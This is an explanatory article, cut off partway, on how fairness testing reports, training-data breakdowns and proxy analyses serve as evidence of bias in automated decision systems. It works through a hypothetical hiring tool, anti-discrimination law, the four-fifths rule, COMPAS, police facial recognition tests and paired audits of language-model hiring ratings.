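# Fairness tests, training-data breakdowns and proxy analysis as evidence of bias in automated decisions

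## How automated decisions can be biased, and what could show it

An automated decision system (or decision system) is software that scores, ranks or selects people, together with the rule that turns its output into a decision. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, hospitals to help with diagnoses, and child protection agencies to choose which families a social worker should visit. They are now common in hiring too. Many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law against discrimination at work.

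An automated decision system can leave one group of people worse off than another even if nobody intended it. This can matter legally when the groups differ in a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. People who argue over whether a system is biased tend to offer three kinds of document. A fairness testing report compares the system's results between groups and explains how the tester made the comparison. A demographic breakdown shows how many people from each group are in the data developers used to build the system. A proxy analysis looks for information that can stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity in a segregated city. These documents cover different parts of the system, so one can reveal a problem that another does not.

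### From past records to a decision

Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. The developers start with training data, which are records of past cases, perhaps everyone who applied over the last five years. Each record contains features, the information about a person that the system will use as input (degree, years of experience, length of the last job). It also contains a label, the recorded outcome that the system is to predict, such as "hired" or "rated above average after a year". A learning algorithm searches the records for combinations of features that go with the label. It produces a model, in effect a formula that turns a new applicant's features into a score, often an estimate of the probability that the label would apply to that person.

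An employer needs a rule to turn scores into decisions. It may set a cut-off and interview everybody who scores above 0.6, or rank the applicants and interview the first fifty. Changing the cut-off can change the mix of people selected even if the model stays the same, so examining the model alone covers only part of the system. The philosophers Fazelpour and Danks (2021) argue in *Algorithmic bias* that the same code may be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because bias also depends on the setting and on what the university wants from the tool.

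Bias can enter well before the cut-off. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained the process to the EEOC step by step, starting with the choice of label. Employers cannot measure "a good employee" directly, so they have to use a measurable substitute, such as sales, length of service or a supervisor's rating, and each substitute may favour different people. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university that predicts "student success" from first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, basing admission or financial aid decisions on those grades may disadvantage them in a way that using second-year grades would not.

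The records used to train a model can also introduce bias. If an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will mark such degrees down, because the training procedure treats every past decision as correct. Some groups may also be scarce in the records, often because the employer hired few of them. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm whose few successful older workers have different credentials from its many successful younger ones; the model will mostly learn to look for the younger workers' credentials. A less visible problem is that an employer knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and adding more records of the same kind does not solve it.

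The features a model uses can also bias its decisions. Some are too coarse. A university's reputation may be a poor guide to an applicant's skills, and if one group attends famous universities less often, a screen that relies on reputation will miss more of that group's able people. Other features cause problems because they predict very well. Evolv, which sold software for predicting which employees would soon leave, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance could also correlate closely with race, and Evolv dropped the feature. Other companies kept it. The Evolv case involved no mistake that better data would correct. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that are "not good enough", which existing law can in theory deal with, from models that are "too good", which it handles badly.

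### An invented hiring tool

The same difficulty appears, with simpler numbers, in a hypothetical tool that screens 1,000 job applicants. Group A has 600 applicants and group B has 400, and the groups differ in a protected characteristic. The tool's only input is whether an applicant has a career gap of over a year, so it does not use group directly. In group A, 20% of applicants have such a gap, compared with 50% in group B.

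Applicants who give the same answer get the same score, so the decision rule advances a fixed share of them, 60% of those without a gap and 10% of those with one. These shares are the same in both groups, and the choice among applicants with the same answer doesn't depend on group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Without a gap | 480 | 200 |
| Advanced from these (60%) | 288 | 120 |
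| With a gap | 120 | 200 |
| Advanced from these (10%) | 12 | 20 |
| Advanced in all | 300 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. For each group it is an average of 60% and 10%, weighted by how common gaps are:

- Group A: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.50
- Group B: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.35

The groups differ by 15 percentage points overall, but there is no difference between them among people with the same work history. The overall difference equals the difference in how common gaps in work history are (30 points) multiplied by the penalty for having one (50 points), or 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If either figure were zero, the disparity would disappear.

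Leaving group membership out of the inputs did not prevent this. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the general reason. If the outcome a model predicts is more common in one group than another, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that difference, and the remaining inputs often contain enough information for it to do so.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

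The characteristics protected by discrimination law vary from place to place. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment, while separate statutes cover age and disability. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* protects nine characteristics in a single list, including age, disability, pregnancy and maternity, and sexual orientation.

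Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A tool that took ten points off the score of every member of group B would be a clear example, and the employer would have little room to defend it. Under Title VII, business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. In Britain an employer can generally justify direct discrimination only where the characteristic is age.

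The invented tool does not use the protected characteristic directly. According to Weerts and colleagues, most American scholars have assumed that a developer avoids disparate treatment by leaving that characteristic out, unless the developer chose the features in order to disadvantage a group. European Union law reaches further. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that a decision based on pregnancy is a decision on grounds of sex, because the two are inseparable. A career gap is much less closely tied to group membership, since half of group B has none and a fifth of group A has one. A claim of direct discrimination against this tool would therefore probably fail.

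Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in American usage, fits automated decisions better. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The American doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, about an electricity company that required a high-school diploma and test scores. The court read the Civil Rights Act as covering practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", so nobody had to prove that the company meant to exclude black workers. According to the legal information site FindLaw, a job requirement has to measure a person's ability to do the specific job, not their general education or intelligence.

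Courts and regulators usually approach such a case through three questions.

**Is there a disparity?** The tool advances 35% of group B and 50% of group A, so group B is at a disadvantage. In the United States, the usual measure of whether such a difference is large enough to matter is the impact ratio, which here is 0.70 (35% divided by 50%).

**Is the rule justified?** Title VII requires that the practice be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The British test is whether the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", and the European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on equal treatment of men and women at work, requires means that are "appropriate and necessary". Burrows asks more simply whether the screen measures what the job requires. Barocas and Selbst say that what the model predicts has to be relevant to the job,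 and that the model has to predict it well enough, though not perfectly. An employer might be able to justify penalising career gaps if its staff lose touch with fast-changing safety rules after a year away, but not if the tool penalises gaps only because past recruiters disliked them.

**Is there a less discriminatory alternative?** A less discriminatory alternative is another rule or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The invented tool advances 440 people. If it ignored career gaps and advanced the same number, 44% of each group would go through (264 from group A and 176 from group B), with no disparity. But the tool uses no other information, so it would be choosing blindly, which is an alternative only if career gaps gave the employer no useful information. A short test of current skills would be a more plausible alternative. A lower cut-off for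 group B would not qualify under Title VII, which forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. Under the American statute, an employer's refusal to adopt a less discriminatory alternative is a separate ground of liability. British and EU law consider alternatives as part of the second question, since a rule is hard to call necessary when a less discriminatory one would do. Who has to prove each of these points also varies.

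The American version of this doctrine is in dispute. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). But it makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

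### A measured difference and a wrong

Much of the disagreement over biased systems comes from the different meanings of "bias". A statistician who calls a system biased may mean only that its results deviate systematically from some standard, while in everyday speech the word is an accusation. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses "bias" for the fact about the system and "fairness" for the moral question. Fazelpour and Danks also start from the neutral sense, and insist that anyone who alleges bias should name the standard. Predictions that match the historical record perfectly are statistically unbiased by that standard, even if the record is the product of unjust treatment.

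The philosophy paper *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case in which a bank's algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears once an analyst controls for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, and they are less likely to repay. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased, so more data about the loans would not settle the question. Some will say it is unbiased because it estimates repayment accurately, while others will say it is biased because it makes an unjust inequality worse.

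The paper goes on to argue against using the word "biased" purely as a description, because calling an algorithm biased normally implies that somebody ought to do something about it, and listeners will hear that demand whatever the speaker intended. The warning is fair, but anyone weighing evidence still needs to distinguish a difference from a wrong, because a tester can measure only the difference. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) builds this distinction into its method. Software searches a model for proxies, and a person then judges whether each use of a proxy is acceptable.

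The hiring tool follows the same pattern as the bank's algorithm. Its 15-point disparity disappears after controlling for career gaps. This doesn't settle whether the tool is unfair, which depends on facts missing from the table: whether people who have spent a year away do the job less well, why group B has more gaps, and what else the employer could have used.

### What each document is evidence about

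A fairness testing report is evidence about a tool's results. For the hiring tool, it would give the two groups' selection rates, 50% and 35%, which would answer the first of the three legal questions. A more thorough tester might also split the applicants by career gap and find that the two groups are selected at the same rate, both among applicants with a gap and among those without one. Both findings would be correct, but a reader who saw only one would misunderstand the tool.

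A demographic breakdown of the training data is evidence about what the system learned from. It could show that the employer's old records contain few members of group B, or that few of those members were labeled "hired". Either would be a reason to suspect the patterns the model learned. But the breakdown doesn't show how the tool treats applicants today. A model trained on equal numbers from each group could still penalize career gaps heavily if past recruiters had marked everyone down for them.

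A proxy analysis gives evidence of how the data led to the results. Here it would find that career gaps are more common in group B and that the tool relies on them, which together account for the whole disparity. Selection rates alone cannot show this, so they don't tell an employer what to fix. As Datta and colleagues point out, a difference in outcomes does not establish its cause, and the cause matters both to the employer's defence and to any repair. An employer who knows that career gaps are responsible can drop them from the tool, or check whether they predict anything about the work.

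## Comparing selection rates and error rates between groups

A fairness test usually starts by counting how many applicants in each group were selected. For this, the tester needs only each applicant's group and the decision. The hiring tool selected 35% of group B and 50% of the other group, which gave group B an impact ratio of 0.70. With more than two groups, the tester divides each group's rate by the highest one.

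Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a disadvantage large enough to deserve a closer look. The hiring tool's ratio is below 0.8, and the tool would have had to advance 160 people from group B, 20 more than it did, to reach that threshold.

### Could the gap be chance?

The same ratio can come from a thousand applicants or from fifty, and a thousand are far better evidence. A two-proportion test takes the numbers into account. The tester starts by supposing that group makes no difference, so that everyone had the same 44% chance of advancing (440 out of 1,000). Even then the two selection rates would rarely match exactly. The standard error measures how far apart they would typically drift by luck:

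√(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The actual difference is 15 points, or about 4.7 standard errors, a figure statisticians call z. If group made no difference, chance would produce a z beyond 1.96, the usual cut-off for statistical significance, in either direction about one time in twenty. It would produce one beyond 4.7 about three times in a million, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

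A 95% confidence interval shows how large the disadvantage might be by giving the range of underlying ratios that fit the data reasonably well. For a ratio, the tester calculates the interval in logarithms, as ln 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(1/140 − 1/400 + 1/300 − 1/600), and converts back. The interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. It excludes 1, so group B really is at a disadvantage. But it includes 0.8, so the tester can't be confident that the ratio would stay below four-fifths if the tool kept screening similar applicants.

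If a small firm uses the same tool on 50 applicants and advances 15 of 30 people from group A and 7 of 20 from group B, the selection rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z is only about 1.05 and the interval runs from 0.35 to 1.40. These data are consistent with a tool that severely disadvantages group B and with one that favours it. One more success in group B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80. If the firm had drawn lots instead, giving everybody the same 44% chance, one group's selection rate would still have fallen below four-fifths of the other's nearly half the time.

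Very large numbers cause the opposite problem, because a significance test will then detect differences too small to matter.

| Applicants (A and B) | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 4.7 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| 30 and 20 | 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.35 to 1.40 |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

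The top and bottom rows have almost the same z, although the gap is 15 points in one and one point in the other. A reader needs both the size of the gap and its uncertainty, and the interval gives both. In the firm with 50 applicants, a real gap of 15 points would reach significance less than one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would mostly reflect how few applicants the firm had.

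### Combinations of characteristics

Even at a large employer, groups become small when a tester looks at combinations of characteristics. Splitting 1,000 applicants by five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands gives 30 groups, averaging 33 people each. Testing every group at the usual 5% significance level would produce one or two false alarms on average, even if the tool treated everyone alike.

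Skipping these combinations can also hide bias, because a tool that turns away older women from one ethnic group may look harmless in the separate figures for women, older people and that ethnic group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a fixed threshold flags differences in small groups that are mostly noise and misses real gaps in large ones. For instance, if 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women get through, the ratio is 0.82 and the system passes, although 900 more women would have got through at the men's rate.

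Ferrara proposes using a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate, which expresses current knowledge as a spread of probabilities, for small ones. The tester also calculates the smallest disparity that the test could detect in a group of that size. This last step is useful with any method, because it shows when a group was too small for the test to reveal a problem.

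### The argument over four-fifths

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the figure of 0.8 to guidance issued in California in 1972. Nobody derived it from a theory of discrimination. According to a recollection they quote, some of the drafters wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. The drafters also wanted a proper statistical test but thought the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out. The federal agencies later also needed a quick method. The EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and had to decide which to take up first.

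Software developers then began using this sorting device as a definition of fairness. Watkins and Chen surveyed the toolkits for testing models, which developers had downloaded at least 600,000 times by February 2022. Most had a suggested threshold of 80%, often under the name "disparate impact", which implies that the ratio settles the legal question, though courts treat it only as a rule of thumb. One toolkit, Aequitas, applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures too, including false positive rates, for which the agencies had never proposed it. Another, Fairlearn, had no suggested threshold. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for one there, found none, and used the 80% from another toolkit. Fairlearn's documentation, *Common fairness metrics*, now lists the four-fifths rule as a very common misuse.

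The ratio also doesn't show how large the gap between the two selection rates is. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two employers. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a gap of half a point, and fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75. The other hires 90% and 73%, a gap of 17 points, and passes with a ratio of 0.81. Watkins and Chen add that the result changes if the tester counts rejections. The second employer rejects Black applicants at nearly three times the rate of white applicants (27% against 10%). If a report gives both selection rates as well as their ratio, readers can see the gap and work out the rejection rates.

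Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer can pick a cut-off score at which the groups' selection rates match, even though one group generally scores lower. If a recruiter then interviews people in order of score, the lower-scoring group is still at a disadvantage. Some tools also have no obvious pool of applicants. When software searches a jobs site and recommends ten people, the selection rate depends on whether the tester counts everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or only those with suitable qualifications.

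There is still a good case for a simple threshold. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) credits the rule in its abstract with "intuitive appeal" and "arithmetic directness", but also finds many ambiguities in it. An employer, an applicant and a regulator can all compute the ratio from the same four numbers. A fixed threshold also makes it harder for a company to see its results first and then decide that the gap is acceptable. And because the ratio measures the size of a gap, it guards against treating a trivial difference as serious just because the sample is huge.

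Raghavan and Kim defend comparing selection rates as a starting point. The comparison doesn't rely on past judgements about who was a good employee, so prejudice in those judgements can't hide a disparity. It can also push companies to look for a model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap. Raghavan and Kim object mainly to using the test mechanically, especially while building a model. A tool that picked people at random would pass, and a developer who removes features and retrains until the ratio reaches the 0.8 needed to pass may not have learned why the gap arose.

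The rule therefore works best for deciding where to look next. An impact ratio of 0.70 among 1,000 applicants is a good reason to investigate the hiring tool, but the same ratio among 50 applicants is a reason to collect more data. A ratio of 0.85 is not a reason to stop investigating if there are many applicants and the gap is clear.

### Stopping early and borrowing thresholds

Collecting more data can be expensive, particularly for an outside auditor who has to submit test cases to somebody else's system. Checking an ordinary significance test after each case and stopping once the results look convincing would reduce the data needed but produce too many false alarms, since every extra check is another chance to be misled by luck. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a procedure for auditors who want to stop early.

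The auditor sets a tolerance, such as a gap of five percentage points between groups. After every case, software compares how well the results so far fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap below it. The auditor stops and finds a violation once the larger gap fits 16 times as well, or finds compliance once the smaller gap fits about five times as well. If the cases run out first, the audit is inconclusive.

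The paper tests this on models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, comparing men and women. When the true gap in selection rates was 17 points, the auditor needed 191 cases on average. When it was 9 points, the average was 2,349, and a quarter of the audits were still inconclusive after 4,000 cases. Gaps in true positive rates, which cover only people who do earn over $50,000, were harder to establish. For one model with a gap of 7.5 points, 80% of audits were inconclusive. The auditors rarely reached a wrong verdict, but they often reached no verdict when the gap was close to the tolerance. A regulator who sets a tolerance should expect this and decide in advance what happens to a system whose audit is inconclusive.

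A fairness threshold may not suit the place where an auditor applies it. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) studied decisions, such as lending, about people in different neighbourhoods. Their measure takes pairs of people with similar merits and counts how often the worse result goes to the person whose neighbourhood has more of the protected group. Even a fair system scores above zero, because some people will have bad luck. How far above depends on the city, because outcomes may cluster for reasons other than bias, such as a local labour market, and in some cities those clusters happen to overlap with where the protected group lives.

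The researchers simulated cities in which they knew whether the system was fair. They set a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of fair systems as unfair in cities without such clusters. In cities with clusters, the same threshold flagged 21.0% of fair systems when the auditor had perfect information about merit and neighbourhoods, and 9.2% when the auditor had to estimate these from data. In one pair of cities, this threshold flagged a fair system and did not flag an unfair one.

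Calculating a separate threshold for each city reduced the false alarms to 6.2% and 3.4%, but it also made the audit less sensitive. With estimated information, the auditor caught 22.4% of the unfair systems, down from 27.4%. A clean result from this kind of audit is therefore weak evidence of fairness, even with careful calibration. These are simulations of one measure, but Raghavan and Kim make a similar point about selection rates. A model may pass in New York and fail in Atlanta because different people apply. A developer who chooses the test data can use this to help a model pass, by adding well-qualified members of the group that the model tends to reject.

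### When the tester knows who was qualified

Selection rates don't measure whether the tool chose qualified people. Suppose the employer somehow learned that, of the 1,000 applicants, 360 in group A and 200 in group B were qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome, in this case being qualified. The base rate is 60% for group A and 50% for group B. Suppose also that the tool advanced 270 of the qualified people in group A and 120 of those in group B.

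A tool that reads only career gaps and picks at random among applicants with the same answer could not identify qualified people as well as these figures imply. We therefore add a recruiter to the example, who reads the applications and chooses which 60% of applicants without a gap, and which 10% of those with one, go through. All the earlier counts stay the same.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
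| Qualified | 360 | 200 |
| Qualified and advanced | 270 | 120 |
| Not qualified | 240 | 200 |
| Not qualified but advanced | 30 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 86% |

The true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the system selects, was 60% in group B and 75% in group A. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom the system selects, was also lower in group B, so members of group B were less likely to be selected whether or not they were qualified.

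Precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, gives a different impression. Of the people who advanced, 90% in group A and 86% in group B were qualified. A manager who met only those people might conclude that the system had slightly favored group B, even though it had rejected 80 of that group's 200 qualified applicants.

Error rates also help to explain the gap in selection rates. If the system had advanced group B's qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rates as group A's, it would have advanced 150 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants from group B. That is about 44% of the group, which would have made the impact ratio 0.875. The difference in base rates accounts for about 6 of the 15 percentage points. The other 9 arise because the system advanced both qualified and unqualified applicants from group B at lower rates than those from group A.

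A system can pass on selection rates and fail badly on error rates, so a report that covers only selection rates can miss a large disparity. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one of their models to select men and women at similar rates, and the gap was only 0.4 percentage points. But among people who actually earned over $50,000, the gap was 32 points.

### Why the measures conflict

A system usually cannot do equally well for both groups on every measure, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be a group's base rate.

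1. Qualified people make up a share p of the group, and the system selects a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of them. The qualified people selected are therefore p × TPR of the whole group.
2. Precision fixes how many unqualified people come with them. At a precision of 90%, there is one unqualified person for every nine qualified ones. In general the ratio is (1 − precision) / precision.
3. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by the share of the group that is unqualified, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate, FPR.

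Putting these together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Suppose the employer improves the system until precision is 90% and the true positive rate is 75% in both groups. The base rates are still 60% and 50%, so the false positive rates have to be:

- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 12.5%
- Group B: 0.5/0.5 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 8.3%

An unqualified applicant in group A is now one and a half times as likely to be selected as one in group B. If the employer equalised the false positive rates instead, precision or the true positive rate would have to differ between the groups. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the system never selects an unqualified person.

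Equal selection rates can also conflict with equal error rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that when base rates differ, a system can have both only if it does no better than chance. They illustrate this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. In one group a third of applicants would repay on time, and in the other a tenth. If the bank's model picks 30% of those who would repay on time and 30% of those who would not in each group, the selection rates and both error rates are equal across the groups. But the model does no better than drawing lots, and its precision is 33% in the first group and 10% in the second.

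The conflict matters more when the groups' base rates are further apart. If the hiring tool has equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups, one group's false positive rate must be 1.5 times the other's. With the bank's base rates, it would have to be 4.5 times the other's.

However, the algebra doesn't require true positive rates to differ, so an employer can't use it to explain why qualified applicants in group B advanced less often. It also assumes the base rates are correct, but they are only as reliable as the records of who was qualified.

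### The COMPAS dispute

These conflicts became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, who were more likely to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. It had a higher false negative rate (the share of actual reoffenders whom the tool missed) for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded by comparing precision, and found that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

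Both sides could be right about the numbers, because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants. Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict for tools that sort people into two categories, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explained it for risk scores. According to Bargh and colleagues, this research showed that designers have to trade one kind of equality against another.

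The choice of measure depends partly on whom a mistake harms, and a tester who reports only one measure makes that choice for the reader. In COMPAS, a positive is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. A person wrongly given that prediction may lose their freedom, which is a strong reason to care about ProPublica's comparison. In hiring, a false positive gives an interview to someone who perhaps shouldn't have had one, and the person with a grievance is the qualified applicant whom the system missed. A judge deciding how much weight to give a score needs to know that it means the same thing for every defendant, which was Northpointe's point.

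### A test of police search software

Face recognition is easier to test than hiring because a tester can know the true identity of everyone involved. British police use Cognitec software to compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with photographs taken at police stations. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of an independent test.

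The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, so the software should have found them. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was absent, so any match was a false positive. The software returns a match only if the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold, and the laboratory tried five different thresholds.

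| Threshold | True positives, everyone | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

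*The last four columns give false positive rates.*

The disparity found depends on the threshold. At 0.90 the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed more people than at 0.80, finding 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. At 0.80 it found almost everyone, but the false positive rates differed between groups. A supplier could truthfully report equal false positive rates at 0.90, or nearly equal true positive rates at 0.80.

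The figures at 0.80 also show why combinations of characteristics matter. The false positive rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers as a whole, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 points, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for Black men. The rate for white volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error just as large. The difference of about five percentage points between Black and white volunteers is therefore much more reliable than the ratio of their rates, which is over a hundred but too unstable to quote.

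A false match harms the person in the database who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. Most false matches come from the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so each group's share of them also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70 and with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. With the same software error rates but searches that followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, the shares were 9% and 29%.

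The Home Office says that when a person is in the database, the software finds them over 99% of the time at the setting police use. On the laboratory's images, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false positive rates differ between groups. Police had a reason to prefer such a setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. In November 2026 police inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

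Better software can remove the trade-off. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at certain thresholds, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and made no false matches in any group. The algebra allows this exception because a system that makes no errors has the same error rates for every group. The result comes from test images, and blurred pictures from real cases may be harder to match. Predictions of who will repay a loan or do well in a job are far less accurate, so lenders and employers can't rely on accuracy to remove the trade-off.

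### Outcomes that nobody sees

Each measure is evidence about a different group of people, and some are much harder to compute than others.

| Measure | What a gap between groups is evidence of | Whose outcomes the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, impact ratio | One group gets the favourable decision less often | Nobody's |
| Precision | Selection is a less reliable sign of being qualified in one group | Everyone selected |
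| True positive rate | Qualified people in one group have a worse chance | Everyone's, including those rejected |
| False positive rate | Unqualified people in one group have a better chance | Everyone's, including those rejected |

For a tool already in use, the last two are subject to the selective labels problem, because the employer never learns how the 560 people it rejected would have performed. Suppose it knows that 120 of the 140 people who advanced from group B were qualified. If 80 of the 260 people it rejected from that group were also qualified, the true positive rate is 60%, as in the example. If only 40 were, the rate is 75%, the same as in group A, and the complaint about qualified applicants has no basis. The employer can't tell from its records which case is true. Without further assumptions, group B's rate could be anything from 32% (if all those rejected were qualified)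 to 100% (if none were).

Raghavan and Kim suggest measuring error rates before the tool goes into use, on data for which the developer already knows the outcomes. For example, a developer who wants to predict how long employees will stay has records of how long past employees stayed. But the employer chose to hire those people, and they may differ from future applicants. If past managers rated one group unfairly, the error rates will also be wrong. Selection rates don't depend on outcomes or managers' ratings, which is a good reason to report them even when error rates are available.

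An employer could also learn about rejected applicants directly, by advancing a small random sample of them and seeing how they do. If it advanced 26 of the 260 rejected applicants from group B and found that 8 were qualified, it could estimate that about 80 of the 260 were. But the 95% interval around that estimate is wide, from roughly 40 to 130. At the bottom of that range, group B would be level with group A, so the employer would need a bigger sample, or several years of small ones, to tell whether the groups differ.

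## Paired tests that change only the signal of group membership

A paired test changes only the signal of group membership in a file, such as the name on an application, and compares the results for the two versions. Both versions describe the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain a difference. This lets a tester check whether equally qualified people get the same result without knowing which real applicants were qualified or what group they belong to, and without waiting to see who does well in the job.

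Social scientists have used this method on human decision-makers for at least fifty years. In one experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some with names common among white Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. They reported in 2004 that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the gap as about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, the gap was 2.1 points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

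Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. These models can read and rate a whole application. A recruiter might notice two matching résumés, but a model that receives each version in a separate request cannot compare them. The tester can also repeat the test thousands of times.

### Building and comparing the pairs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested models on applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They worked in six steps:

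1. **Collect real files.** They had 801 applications, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview.
2. **Remove whatever could contradict a new identity.** This included names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife.
3. **Create the versions.** Each application became eight, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Every version got a name that strongly signals its group, with matching pronouns. The college came at random from the same three for everybody.
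4. **Check the signal.** The researchers asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.
5. **Run every version with the same instructions.** The models rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").
6. **Compare the groups' average ratings.** Every group had the same 801 applications behind it.

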